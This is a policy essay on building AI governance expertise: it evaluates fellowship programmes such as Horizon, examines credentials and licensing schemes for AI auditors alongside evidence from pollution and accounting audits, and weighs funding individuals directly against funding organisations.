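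When fellowships end, Horizon helps fellows look for permanent jobs. Some fellows spend their first year at a think tank and their second in government, or the reverse. Georgetown University's *Alumni Profiles* describes one of them, Brian O'Neil, who finished a master's degree in biological threats in 2025 and was due to start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, before moving to the executive branch.

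Horizon has added cheaper programmes for people it cannot place as fellows. According to a January job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (Horizon Institute for Public Service, 2026), its part-time Career Accelerator served more than 60 people in two pilot rounds and committed about $400,000 in career grants, an average of under $7,000 per person. Horizon planned to expand the programme to 100–150 or more people a year. It also runs a three-day workshop in Washington, which 42 people attended in 2025. *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (La Follette School of Public Affairs, 2026) lists the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation as co-host of the 2026 workshop. The foundation has also taken Horizon fellows, which gives the network links to Republican offices that a group funded mainly by Open Philanthropy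 might otherwise lack.

### Two other routes into government

Similar programmes existed before Horizon. TechCongress places people with technical skills in Congress, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has long placed scientists and engineers across the government. Most of the details in the table come from TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs* and Caltech's *Public Policy & Public Service Fellowships*.

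| | Horizon | TechCongress | AAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where fellows work | Executive branch, Congress or think tanks | Congress | Congress or federal agencies |
| Length | 6 or 12 months, possibly renewable | January to October for early-career fellows | 12 months, from September |
| Who can apply | From students to people with long careers | Two to six years' experience for early-career fellows; a separate mid-career level | From recent PhDs to retired scientists |
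| Annual rate of pay | $78,000 to $190,000 or more | $73,500 or $96,720 | From about $75,000 in an older listing |

TechCongress fellows work close to lawmaking. TechCongress (2026) reports that 16 fellows arrived in January and spent three weeks learning how Congress works before joining their offices. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* says that they will probably advise on technology policy and will not build software for the office. But the fellowship lasts only ten months and a Congress lasts two years, so a fellow may leave before the bill she worked on comes to a vote. TechCongress provides up to three sessions with a career coach to help fellows plan what to do next. Horizon offers a wider choice of hosts, and its longer placements give fellows more time to find a permanent job, although a fellow at a think tank is further from the decisions.

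The AAAS programme has the widest range of ages, from the late twenties to the early seventies. A retired engineer can offer a committee experience that recent graduates lack, but she is unlikely to start a thirty-year career in government. Younger fellows are the better investment for a funder who wants to build a network of future senior officials, though an office with an urgent technical question might prefer the engineer.

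Horizon's fellows attended the TechCongress launch event in January, so fellows from the two programmes can meet in their first weeks in Congress. The two programmes expected to place 51 people in total in 2026, fewer than one for every ten members of Congress, and many of Horizon's fellows work outside Congress. Zwetsloot has said that fellowships alone are not a long-term solution, because they are too small and the government needs its own permanent expertise.

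### What Horizon's results leave out

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving to charity, evaluated Horizon no later than January 2025. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, its evaluation, reported that Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows and that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge based its assessment on interviews with several current and former fellows and other people in policy, and cautioned that it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

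The later figures all come from Horizon itself. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, the call for that year's class, again gave a figure of 100%, but this counted alumni who had gone to graduate school as well as those in policy jobs. In January 2026, Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows, was preparing 35 more, and said that a "large majority" of alumni stayed in policy and public service. The call for 2027 puts the share who moved into full-time policy and government jobs at over 90%. These figures are impressive, and the differences between them probably reflect what Horizon chose to count more than any decline.

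None of the figures measures how many alumni would have gone into policy without the fellowship. In a hypothetical programme of 100 fellows, 90 stay in policy. If 60 of the 100 would have entered policy anyway, the programme has added 30 people. Each of the 30 also takes a job that someone else would have done. If that person would have been 70% as useful, the gain from each appointment is 30% of a fellow's work, and the total gain is 30 × 0.3 = 9, or the work of 9 fellows.

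The next table changes the two invented assumptions and leaves the headline figure at 90 out of 100.

| Fellows who would have entered policy anyway | Other candidate 30% as useful | 70% as useful | 90% as useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 21 | 7 |
| 60 | 21 | 9 | 3 |
| 80 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

A 90% retention rate could therefore mean a gain of 49 fellows or of only one. The assumptions also change the cost per fellow gained. At the middle rate of pay, a year's fellowship costs up to $153,000 before any spending on staff or training, so 100 of them cost up to $15.3 million. That is $170,000 for each fellow who stays, but $1.7 million for each of the nine whose work is a net gain.

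The limited evidence on the first assumption is mixed. All the fellows whom Founders Pledge interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but people tend to speak well of a programme that has just found them a job. Founders Pledge also noted that fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates enter government. That figure is a poor estimate of how many Horizon fellows would have done so without the programme, because everyone who applies already wants to work in policy. O'Neil, for instance, had gone to Georgetown for his master's degree to move towards policy before he became a fellow. Horizon probably did not give him the idea of working in policy, though it may have found him a better job or found him one sooner.

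The calculation also leaves out three effects. The person who loses the job to a fellow will usually do something else useful, which makes the true gain larger. A fellow who would otherwise have worked on AI safety at a company gives up that work, which makes the gain smaller. And some fellows would have entered policy anyway but now do a more important job or do it better.

The largest omission is the work fellows do during the placement. Because Horizon pays the salary, an office can take a fellow without giving up another employee, so the fellow is more likely to add to the office's work than to replace someone else. In the first class, one fellow helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' programme of free Covid tests and masks, in a new office that might have struggled to find staff. If most placements are like that one, the fellowship could be worth its cost even if it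 has little effect on anyone's later career. But the benefit would then come from a year of extra staffing, which would weaken the case for a lasting network.

### How a fellowship could measure its effect

An older fellowship, the Olin Fellows programme, shows how hard it is to judge a programme's effect from its fellows alone. The Federalist Society and the John M. Olin Foundation ran it jointly, giving conservatives and moderates who wanted to become law professors one or two paid years at a law school. In a passage quoted by Cady (2010), Teles wrote that it was too early to tell whether the programme had worked. He also found it very difficult to separate its effect from changes in legal culture and from law schools' greater willingness to hire conservatives.

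Manne ran a different programme, also called the Olin Fellows, which helped economics students take law degrees. According to Muehlhauser, 16 of its 33 fellows found academic posts. This success rate is much lower than Horizon's, but the effect per fellow could be larger, because few economics students would have gone to law school without the money.

Evaluating AI fellowships involves the same difficulty that Teles faced. Interest in AI has grown enormously in Washington since 2022, so a specialist would now find it easier to get a policy job even without a Horizon fellowship. The best way around this is to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, because both groups looked for work in the same market and had shown the same interest in government.

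A programme with more good applicants than places could make this comparison fair by drawing lots. With 35 places, for example, it could give 25 to the strongest applicants and fill the other ten at random from the next twenty. Everyone admitted would still be a good applicant, and the selectors would lose little, since they can hardly be sure who is 28th and who is 41st. Two years later, the programme could compare how many of the ten admitted at random and the ten turned away worked in policy.

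One year's lottery, with ten winners and ten losers, would be too small to settle whether the fellowship affects careers. If the fellowship raised the share of people going into policy from 60% to 90%, the programme would need about 30 people in each group, or three classes, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If 80% would have gone into policy anyway, it would need about 200 in each group, or twenty years of lotteries. Several fellowships could shorten the wait by pooling their results. Even a three-year trial would be worth running, because a funder could learn from it whether the effect on careers was large.

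Programmes that refuse to select applicants by lottery have an easier option, which is to compare those who scored just above the cut-off with those who scored just below it, if they have kept the selectors' scores. Horizon has selected several classes since 2022, and many of its unsuccessful applicants must have public career profiles, so someone could start this comparison now. The method needs more people than a lottery, and it works badly if selectors made many exceptions to the scores.

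Either comparison would replace the guess that 60 out of 100 would have entered policy anyway. The programme could replace the other guess by asking employers who hire its alumni how the runner-up for the job compared. Recording which offices people joined, how long they stayed and what they worked on would also help, since a fellow who drafts chip rules and one who answers constituents' letters count equally in the present figures.

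Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would probably understate the network's effect. Fellows may pass news of vacancies to friends who were rejected, and Horizon might help rejected applicants through its accelerator or workshops. Both would help more of the rejected applicants get policy jobs, which would shrink the gap between the groups. Horizon could correct for some of this by asking everyone in the comparison how they heard about their jobs and who recommended them.

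## The case for credentials, and the evidence on whether they work

An employer with the right contacts can check an expert's competence by phoning a former colleague. Regulators and judges often lack such contacts, and they usually have to give reasons for trusting an expert that strangers would accept. Suppose an AI company tells a regulator that an outside firm has checked its safeguards against misuse. The firm may have spent two months trying to break the model, or it may have read the company's documents and interviewed three managers. An official who has never tested a model might find both reports equally convincing and learn of the difference only after an accident. Advocates of credentials say that someone qualified to judge auditors should vouch for the good ones in advance.

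### When a credential is informative

In the model the economist Michael Spence set out in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), a credential separates able people from less able ones only if the reward for holding it justifies the money, time and effort of earning it for able people but not for less able people, who find it harder to earn.

Suppose half of all AI auditors do work worth $200,000 a year to their clients, and the other half do work worth $100,000. Clients who can't tell them apart pay everyone the average, $150,000. Then someone introduces an exam, and clients start paying $200,000 to auditors who have passed and $100,000 to those who haven't. Passing is now worth $100,000 a year. Preparing costs an able auditor $20,000 in fees and lost working time, so she takes the exam. A weak one would need $120,000 worth of study and resits, so he doesn't, and clients who pay more for a certified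 auditor get the more valuable work.

This can work even if the exam teaches nothing, but only if passing stays expensive for weak auditors. If a crash course lets them pass for $30,000, they will all take it, clients will go back to paying $150,000, and every auditor will be poorer by the cost of the exam. A law can do similar damage by making the certificate more valuable. If companies must hire certificate holders and the extra demand pushes holders' pay to $250,000, the reward for passing rises to $150,000 and weak auditors will find the exam worth taking. They will keep joining until pay falls to $220,000. A compulsory credential therefore needs a harder exam than an optional one.

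Even a credential that sorts people perfectly may not be worth having. Suppose clients would pay $200,000 for an able auditor and $100,000 for a weak one, and nine auditors in ten are able. Without an exam, clients can't tell them apart, so they pay everyone the average of $190,000. With an exam, an able auditor earns $200,000 but spends $20,000 to pass, leaving her $180,000. She would be better off if the exam didn't exist, but if she skipped it, clients would take her for a weak auditor and pay her $100,000.

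Spence also assumed that employers eventually discover how good their staff are and adjust their pay. Clients of AI auditors may never learn how good the auditors are, because if a model causes no disaster, the client can't tell whether the audit was good or the model would have been harmless anyway. A worthless certificate could therefore keep its reputation for years.

### From fellowships to licences

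Spence's condition explains why some informal credentials work well. MATS, a programme for AI safety researchers, is hard to get into, and a weak applicant can't easily buy a place. An employer can therefore treat admission as a sign of ability, even without knowing what the fellows learned. But the selectors decide in private, and a regulator who rejected an auditor for lacking a particular fellowship would have trouble defending that decision in court.

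Officials can write formal credentials into rules. Clients who think a certificate is worthless can still hire someone without one, but not if the law requires a licence.

A public register lists the people or firms in a trade, and its value depends on what they must do to join. Some registers only publish names, while others first require applicants to show their skills and experience to a professional body. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses "registration" in the second sense, with dentists and teachers as examples. A register also amounts to a licence if nobody may practise without joining it.

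### Exams and standards for AI

In March 2024, the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body for people in data protection, launched an exam for individuals seeking its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate (IAPP, 2024). The syllabus has six main parts and covers what a practitioner should do to help an organisation use AI safely. According to Training Camp, a company that sells courses, candidates need no earlier qualification and most come from privacy or compliance work. When the IAPP put its own course on sale, its president, Trevor Hughes, said the world needed tens of thousands of people to do this work.

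An exam that anyone may take, with a course to prepare for it, probably separates people who have studied AI governance from people who haven't. That is useful to a bank looking for someone to write its AI policy. Passing the exam is much weaker evidence that a person could find a dangerous flaw in an advanced model.

Two international standards apply to organisations. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out a management system for AI, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews a company uses to keep its AI under control. A company can pay an outside body to certify that it meets the standard. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for these certifiers. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that certifiers' staff needed specific competence criteria because the market was new. Accreditors in turn assess the certifiers. UKAS, Britain's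 national accreditation service, has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify against 42001.

A customer who trusts an ISO 42001 certificate is trusting the company to follow its procedures, the certifier to check those procedures properly and the accreditor to check the certifier. The certificate covers only how a company manages AI, so even a well-managed company can release a dangerous model if nobody knows how to test for the danger.

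The British government wants a profession of AI assurance, its term for checking and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. In September 2025 it estimated that 524 companies worked in the British market, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy. It also admitted that the quality of their services was unclear. Some certificates existed, but officials found their quality difficult to judge, and none had been issued by a body accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

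The government considered three remedies: certifying or registering individuals, certifying particular methods such as a bias audit, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with individuals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. As preparation, it first asked a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills auditors need. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that BCS, the chartered institute for computing, leads the consortium's work on professionalisation. The government also announced an £11 million fund, which is for new assurance tools rather than exams.

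### The new laws on auditors

American states have moved faster. Two Californian bills became law on 9 September 2026. From January 2029, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) will bar anyone from offering or conducting a "covered AI audit" without joining a public register. Such an audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law on AI.

AB 1405 licenses auditors without requiring them to pass an exam. Applicants submit their contact details, any certificates they hold, a description of up to 500 words and the procedure they follow, with trade secrets redacted. Once registered, they must assign people with the necessary skills to each audit, keep records for ten years, and state in every report what they were unable to examine. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the register. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from working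 for a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them only during the audit.

California's other law creates a higher, voluntary tier. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must decide by January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and the measurements they plan to use, and the agency must consider whether their staff have enough technical expertise. Companies don't have to hire one of these organizations, but doing so may help a company that is sued over harm from its AI, because the audit counts as relevant evidence, although it doesn't settle the case.

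Illinois has made audits compulsory for the largest developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They will have to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they have complied with the act and whether their internal controls are adequate. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit, and give the report to the state. The auditor must have "appropriate expertise", which leaves much to the judgement of the developer hiring them. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and certain other duties start in January 2028.

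The table sets out what a holder or auditor has to show under each scheme, and who bears the cost.

| Scheme | Kind of credential | What it takes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP | Certification of individuals | Passing an exam | Candidates or their employers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification of an organisation's management | Passing an outside body's audit | The organisation |
| California AB 1405 | Compulsory register of auditors | Supplying information; no exam | Auditors, through annual fees |
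| California SB 813 | Voluntary state designation | Meeting criteria the state has yet to write | The state runs it; companies may pay for audits |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory audit | Appropriate expertise and no conflict of interest | The developer |

Professional bodies, standards organisations and states built nearly all of this, and philanthropists had at most an indirect role. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit, as the outside group that proposed the bill, so Fathom's donors probably helped to fund the idea. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that another non-profit, Secure AI, supported compulsory audits in Illinois. OpenAI and Anthropic also backed the Illinois bill.

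Donors may have stayed away from credentials because exam fees from candidates and certificate fees from companies can cover the costs, whereas few people will pay to found a think tank. But nobody has an obvious commercial reason to study whether people who pass the exams do better audits than people who fail, so that research would suit a donor.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there with a high potential to pollute already had to commission a yearly audit from an officially approved auditor, whom they chose and paid themselves. This system resembles the one now taking shape for AI.

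The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system, which assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with that team's.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

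For anyone designing a credential, the most useful result is that auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. They had the same training and official approval in both, so a harder exam would have done little to reduce false reporting. They knew how to measure pollution, but the old system gave them a reason not to record what they measured.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the lottery, the central fund, the repeat measurements or the bonus. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney and compare its reading with the first team's, while two competent teams testing a model for dangerous abilities could disagree in good faith. The trial is still the best evidence available on what happens when a company picks its own inspector,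 and the American laws keep that arrangement.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A lottery | The developer | The company, if it wants an audit |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer | Usually the company |
| How pay relates to findings | The plant and auditor agree a price | Fixed fee, later a bonus for accuracy | Pay can't depend on the result | Pay can't depend on the result |
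| Who checks the auditor | No routine second measurement | A second team, at random | State officials receive the report | The state can withdraw the designation |

According to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), auditors in Illinois may have no financial interest in the developer beyond their fee. That rule and the ban on pay by result remove the most direct financial incentives to write a favorable report, but the auditor still wants to be hired again. Suppose she charges $2 million a year and expects to keep a satisfied client for another five years. This year's fee is the same whatever she writes, but a harsh report puts $10 million of future fees at risk. The Illinois law applies to only a handful of large companies, so an auditor known for harsh reports can't easily replace a lost client.

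Publishing the reports should help, since rivals, journalists and researchers can look for mistakes in whatever the company hasn't redacted. There is also some evidence from accountancy that checking the auditors works. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied foreign companies listed in the United States. The American audit regulator could inspect these companies' auditors in some countries but not in others. The auditors it could inspect reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive. The study was not a randomised trial, and the two groups of countries differed in other ways, but the finding agrees with the one from Gujarat.

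### What licences do to quality, price and entry

Licensing keeps some people out of an occupation. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, compared places on either side of American state borders where only one side required a licence for an occupation. They found that licensing reduced the number of people in an occupation by an average of 17–27%.

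*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) provides the broadest recent estimate of whether customers get enough in return for higher prices. It covers occupations that some states license and others don't. Licensing raised wages and lowered employment. Customers valued licensed workers more, which suggests that quality rose or at least that people believed it had, but the added value offset only 80% of the price increase, or about $8 for every $10 added to a bill. Workers also lost on average, because higher wages covered only 60% of the cost of the required training. Kleiner and Soltas estimate the total loss at 12% of the value that the occupation creates for workers and customers together.

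The case for licensing looks weaker in home repairs. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2024), Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and colleagues studied a large website where people hire plumbers, painters and other tradespeople. Stricter licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with greater customer satisfaction. Customers paid more attention to prices and reviews than to whether a tradesperson had a licence.

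Licensing did much better with midwives in the early twentieth century. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson et al., 2020) used the different dates on which American states and cities began to license midwives to estimate that licensing cut deaths among mothers by around 7%. A bad midwife could kill an expectant mother, who also couldn't learn from a bad choice as easily as someone hiring a painter can.

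An AI audit is closer to midwifery than to house painting, because clients can't readily judge the work and a bad audit may harm people who had no say in choosing the auditor. But licensing can only help if examiners know what good practice is. By 1900 doctors knew a lot about preventing infection in childbirth, and midwives could learn it and be tested on it. AI auditors don't yet have practices that are as well tested, so a strict licence introduced now might impose the costs that Kleiner and Soltas measured without the benefit that midwives' patients received.

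### Knowledge that goes out of date

Anyone who passed the AIGP exam in spring 2024 did so before California, New York or Illinois enacted their laws on advanced models and before ISO published its standard for certifiers. Their certificate will reflect current knowledge in 2027 only if they have kept learning. IAPP expected this problem and said when it released the syllabus that it would review the content every six months. Those reviews keep the exam current for new candidates but don't update what earlier candidates know.

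Certifying methods could be worse than certifying people. The British government worried that certifying a particular way of auditing would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and would discourage firms from changing a method once they had paid for approval. It pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Approval under that scheme takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have stayed out because of the cost. At that pace, an AI company might replace its model before the auditor's method was certified.

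Defenders of credentials can reply that much of an auditor's job changes slowly. AB 1405 bars auditors from auditing their own work and requires them to keep their evidence and list any gaps in the access the company gave them. An auditor who learned these habits on 2024 models still needs them. Exams can also spread new knowledge, because students study what they expect to be tested on. Advocates of geriatrics sought more questions about old age in medical licensing exams for this reason. It is probably more sensible to test people on evidence, independence and reporting, and to leave technical methods to guidance that experts can revise in weeks.

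### People without the usual background

The best person to examine a model may be a researcher who has spent years breaking models and has never worked in compliance. She could already take the AIGP exam. But according to Training Camp, ISACA, an association of information systems auditors, offers its AI audit credential only to people who already hold one of three qualifications in accounting, internal audit or information systems audit. A regulator that required this credential would exclude her but could admit an accountant who had never tested a model.

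John Barrios found that accountancy has lost good people this way. In *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (2022), he studied an American rule that raised the education required of new accountants to 150 hours of university credit, about a year more than before. States adopted the rule at different times, so he could compare them. Fewer people entered the profession, and the rule deterred strong candidates as well as weak ones. Those who entered under the stricter rule did no better at work by the measures he could find. A long course is expensive for everyone, including able people with other offers, so it meets Spence's condition poorly.

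Research on teachers also casts doubt on using credentials to rank individuals. *What Does Certification Tell Us About Teacher Effectiveness?* (Thomas Kane, Jonah Rockoff and Douglas Staiger, 2008) found that certified and uncertified teachers in New York City differed little, on average, in how much their pupils learned, but that teachers with the same certification status differed a great deal.

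Applying skill requirements to teams rather than individuals could avoid much of this harm. California's register requires the people on an audit to have the necessary skills "collectively", so a firm can pair a researcher who tests models for weaknesses with an accountant who knows how to document evidence. This is consistent with a study of AI auditors' skills by the British government and the Alan Turing Institute. It found that governance audits need leadership and strategy skills, technical audits need deep knowledge of models, and every auditor has to understand risks and regulation. Few people have all these skills, and firms mostly train auditors in-house because suitable courses are scarce or expensive.

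### A seal on a weak audit

Business groups opposed compulsory audits and the register, arguing that the standards didn't exist yet. TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, told Illinois legislators that the state would force private auditors to make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certifications. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could already do the work. In California, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the register premature and warned that without clear standards it would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public hearings.

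Companies that want to avoid audits have an interest in calling them premature, but the critics also have support from the British government, which wants audits. Its roadmap described technical standards for AI as still developing and cited an estimate that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use harmful metrics. An auditor could apply such a tool carefully and still issue a confident report that was wrong.

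California's register may add to the confusion. Applicants face no test, so a careless firm can get a registration number too, and auditors must display their numbers on all their advertisements. The state will publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but customers are more likely to see an official-looking number in an advertisement than a disclaimer on a government website.

At the same hearing, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, called the register a good first step and compared AI audits to the financial audits that business depends on. The comparison is fair but perhaps less reassuring than he intended, because licensed accountants at Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a regulator to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Lamoreaux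 later found that this kind of inspection improves audits.

A stronger defence of the register is that a state must be able to identify auditors before it can discipline them. Once each firm has a number, officials can connect complaints from different clients, compare a firm's reports over ten years and remove it from the trade. They could later add an exam or a system of repeat audits for the same firms. Waiting until everyone agrees on standards would also mean waiting for experience that auditors can gain only by doing audits. Some shortage of qualified people is likely by the Illinois deadline.

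A donor could improve the system more cheaply by paying for repeat audits than by paying for another certificate. If auditors completed ten audits a year and a second team repeated two of them, chosen at random, each audit would have a one in five chance of being repeated. An auditor who signed one false report a year for five years would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one of those audits repeated. The second team would need the developer's permission or a legal right of access, and companies are reluctant to show outsiders their models. But Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried out secure computing environments in which an evaluator can test an AI system without the company revealing its secrets.

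## The case for funding people and campaigns directly

A certificate or a well-known fellowship is most useful to someone who can't judge an expert's work. Some donors think they can judge it, or can find advisers who will, and would rather pay capable people and political campaigns directly. They believe established programmes overlook some of the best people and that grants to individuals are quicker and cheaper. Many also think spending on research and training has left too little for the people who try to get laws passed.

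### People whom the programmes miss

A funder in London might receive an application from a lawyer in Nairobi who has drafted AI guidelines for a professional body, taught classes for officials and published several essays, all unpaid. The staff have never heard of the professional body and know none of her referees. A second applicant, whose work is no better, has completed a fellowship that two of the staff once attended. They can check his record in an afternoon by calling people they know, while checking hers might take a week. He will probably get the money, even if nobody is prejudiced against her.

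The advantage then grows. A think tank hires the second applicant because he has the background its staff expect, and the think tank's name on his résumé makes his next application easier to approve. Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world evaluate AI safety grants seriously. As budgets grow, they will have less time for applicants they don't know, so much of the new money may go to people who have been funded before.

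Supporters of direct funding would send scouts, as football clubs and venture capitalists do, to places where funders know few people. A scout could judge the lawyer's ability better by reading her guidelines and talking to the officials she taught than by looking for a famous employer on her CV.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has accepted part of this argument. In its first public call for founders, it announced a talent scouts programme and a bounty for successful referrals, and it expected many of its most promising leads to come from scouts, referrals and events. But a bounty rewards people for recommending those they already know, so scouts in the usual cities may find more of the same kinds of candidates. A call for founders also doesn't help a good researcher who wants to spend two years working alone.

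There seems to be no direct evidence on whether scouts find better people than fellowships do. A funder could test this fairly cheaply by giving grants to people scouts had found, then having reviewers grade their work alongside work by recent fellows, with the names hidden. At the $3,000 average of BlueDot's rapid grants, $100,000 would pay for about 33 people found by scouts.

### Quick, cheap and easy to end

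A grant to one person can start within weeks and costs little. The proposed research centre modelled on RAND would spend about $860,000 a year on each scholar. The same money would support eight independent researchers at $100,000 each, although they would be more junior and have no assistants or office.

The saving is larger if the funder can stop paying people whose work disappoints. If it funds ten people for a year at $100,000 each, finds that two are excellent and renews only those two for four more years, it spends $1.8 million. That buys ten years of excellent work, five from each person, at $180,000 per year. An organisation that employed all ten for five years would spend $5 million, or $500,000 per year of excellent work. A good director would dismiss some of the weaker staff, but probably not after only a year.

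This calculation assumes that the funder can recognise excellence after a year. The best-known study of funding people rather than projects suggests that it often takes longer.

### The Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but urged him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it very unlikely to work. He put almost all his effort into the third anyway, although he would have lost his NIH funding if it had failed. In 2007 that work won him a share of a Nobel Prize.

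*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses this story to introduce a study of whether scientists take more risks when a funder backs them rather than a specific project. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research organisation, funds scientists this way. It usually appointed the scientists in the study for five years, judged them leniently at the first review, and gave anyone it dropped two more years of funding. A typical NIH grant paid for a specified project for three to five years and was hard to renew if the project failed.

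The study followed 73 scientists the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. It compared them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but depended on other funders, especially the NIH. Azoulay and his co-authors gave more weight to prize winners who had closely resembled the Howard Hughes scientists before the appointments, and left out 49 people who had no good match.

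A Howard Hughes appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by an estimated 39%. The increase was 55% for papers among the most cited 5% in the life sciences, and 97% for those in the top 1%. The Howard Hughes scientists also published about 35% more papers that did worse, by citations, than anything they had written before their appointment. If they were simply more talented than the comparison group, they should have had fewer such papers, so the increase suggests that the appointment led them to take more risks.

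The study was not a randomised experiment, and the institute's judges may have picked scientists who would have done original work anyway. The Howard Hughes scientists also had generous budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than scientists with NIH funding. Some of their citations may have come from the prestige of the appointment. A later study co-written by Azoulay, described in The Scientist's *The HHMI Bump*, found that citations to some papers jumped just after one of their authors joined the institute.

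The size of the effect also depends on the comparison group. In an early version of the study, reported by MIT News, the Howard Hughes scientists produced three times as many top-1% papers as the prize winners, but only 50% more than scientists with MERIT grants, a longer NIH award for researchers with strong records. The Howard Hughes and MERIT scientists produced about the same number of top-5% papers. Long and secure funding may therefore explain part of the advantage, whoever provides it.

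For funders of AI governance, the main limitation is that the study compares funding people with funding projects, not with funding organisations. Both groups of scientists worked in universities or similar bodies, where a Howard Hughes investigator typically led 10 to 25 people. Candidates also had to be nominated by their universities. The study supports giving able people several years of money and letting them choose their own questions, but a think tank can also do that.

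The study also weakens the case for grants that are easy to end. The Howard Hughes scientists did no better than the comparison group for three years after their appointment and pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder who reviewed them after a year would have seen no reason to continue. The institute has since lengthened its appointments from five years to seven. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) quotes the institute's explanation that stable support lets researchers take more risk.

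Short grants also make researchers spend more of their time applying for funding. Scientists usually start applying to renew an NIH grant about a year before it ends, according to *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024). With the same lead time, someone with a one-year grant would have to start applying on the first day, whereas a five-year grant leaves four years before the next application.

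Quick grants are probably best for work that a funder can judge quickly, such as a legal memo or a trip to testify before a committee. Evidence from science funding also offers some support for making many small grants. *Big Science vs. Little Science* found that two small grants produced 20% more high-impact articles than one large grant. The best article by one well-funded researcher received 14% fewer citations, on average, than the best by a random pair who each had half as much money. Funders can't reliably predict who will produce an important paper, so backing two people gives them a better chance of funding someone who does.

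### What a grantee working alone lacks

A scientist at a university has colleagues who can warn her that an idea has already failed. Someone who studies AI policy alone at home may spend three months on a clause that a committee has already dropped, with nobody to tell her. She may also struggle to get officials to read her work. Even Ash Carter, at Harvard, needed Carnegie's president to arrange his meeting with Nunn and Lugar.

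A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives many of its grants to individuals, has said that a job in an existing organisation would often suit applicants better than working independently or starting something new. The manager was also glad that AI policy had enough organisations to take on many junior people. Those jobs exist because other donors funded the organisations.

A funder can also pay a chosen person to work inside an organisation, as Open Philanthropy did in many of its early governance grants. The person gets colleagues and a respected affiliation, and the funder still decides whom to support. Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointments are similar, although the institute's investigators get more time and freedom than most policy researchers.

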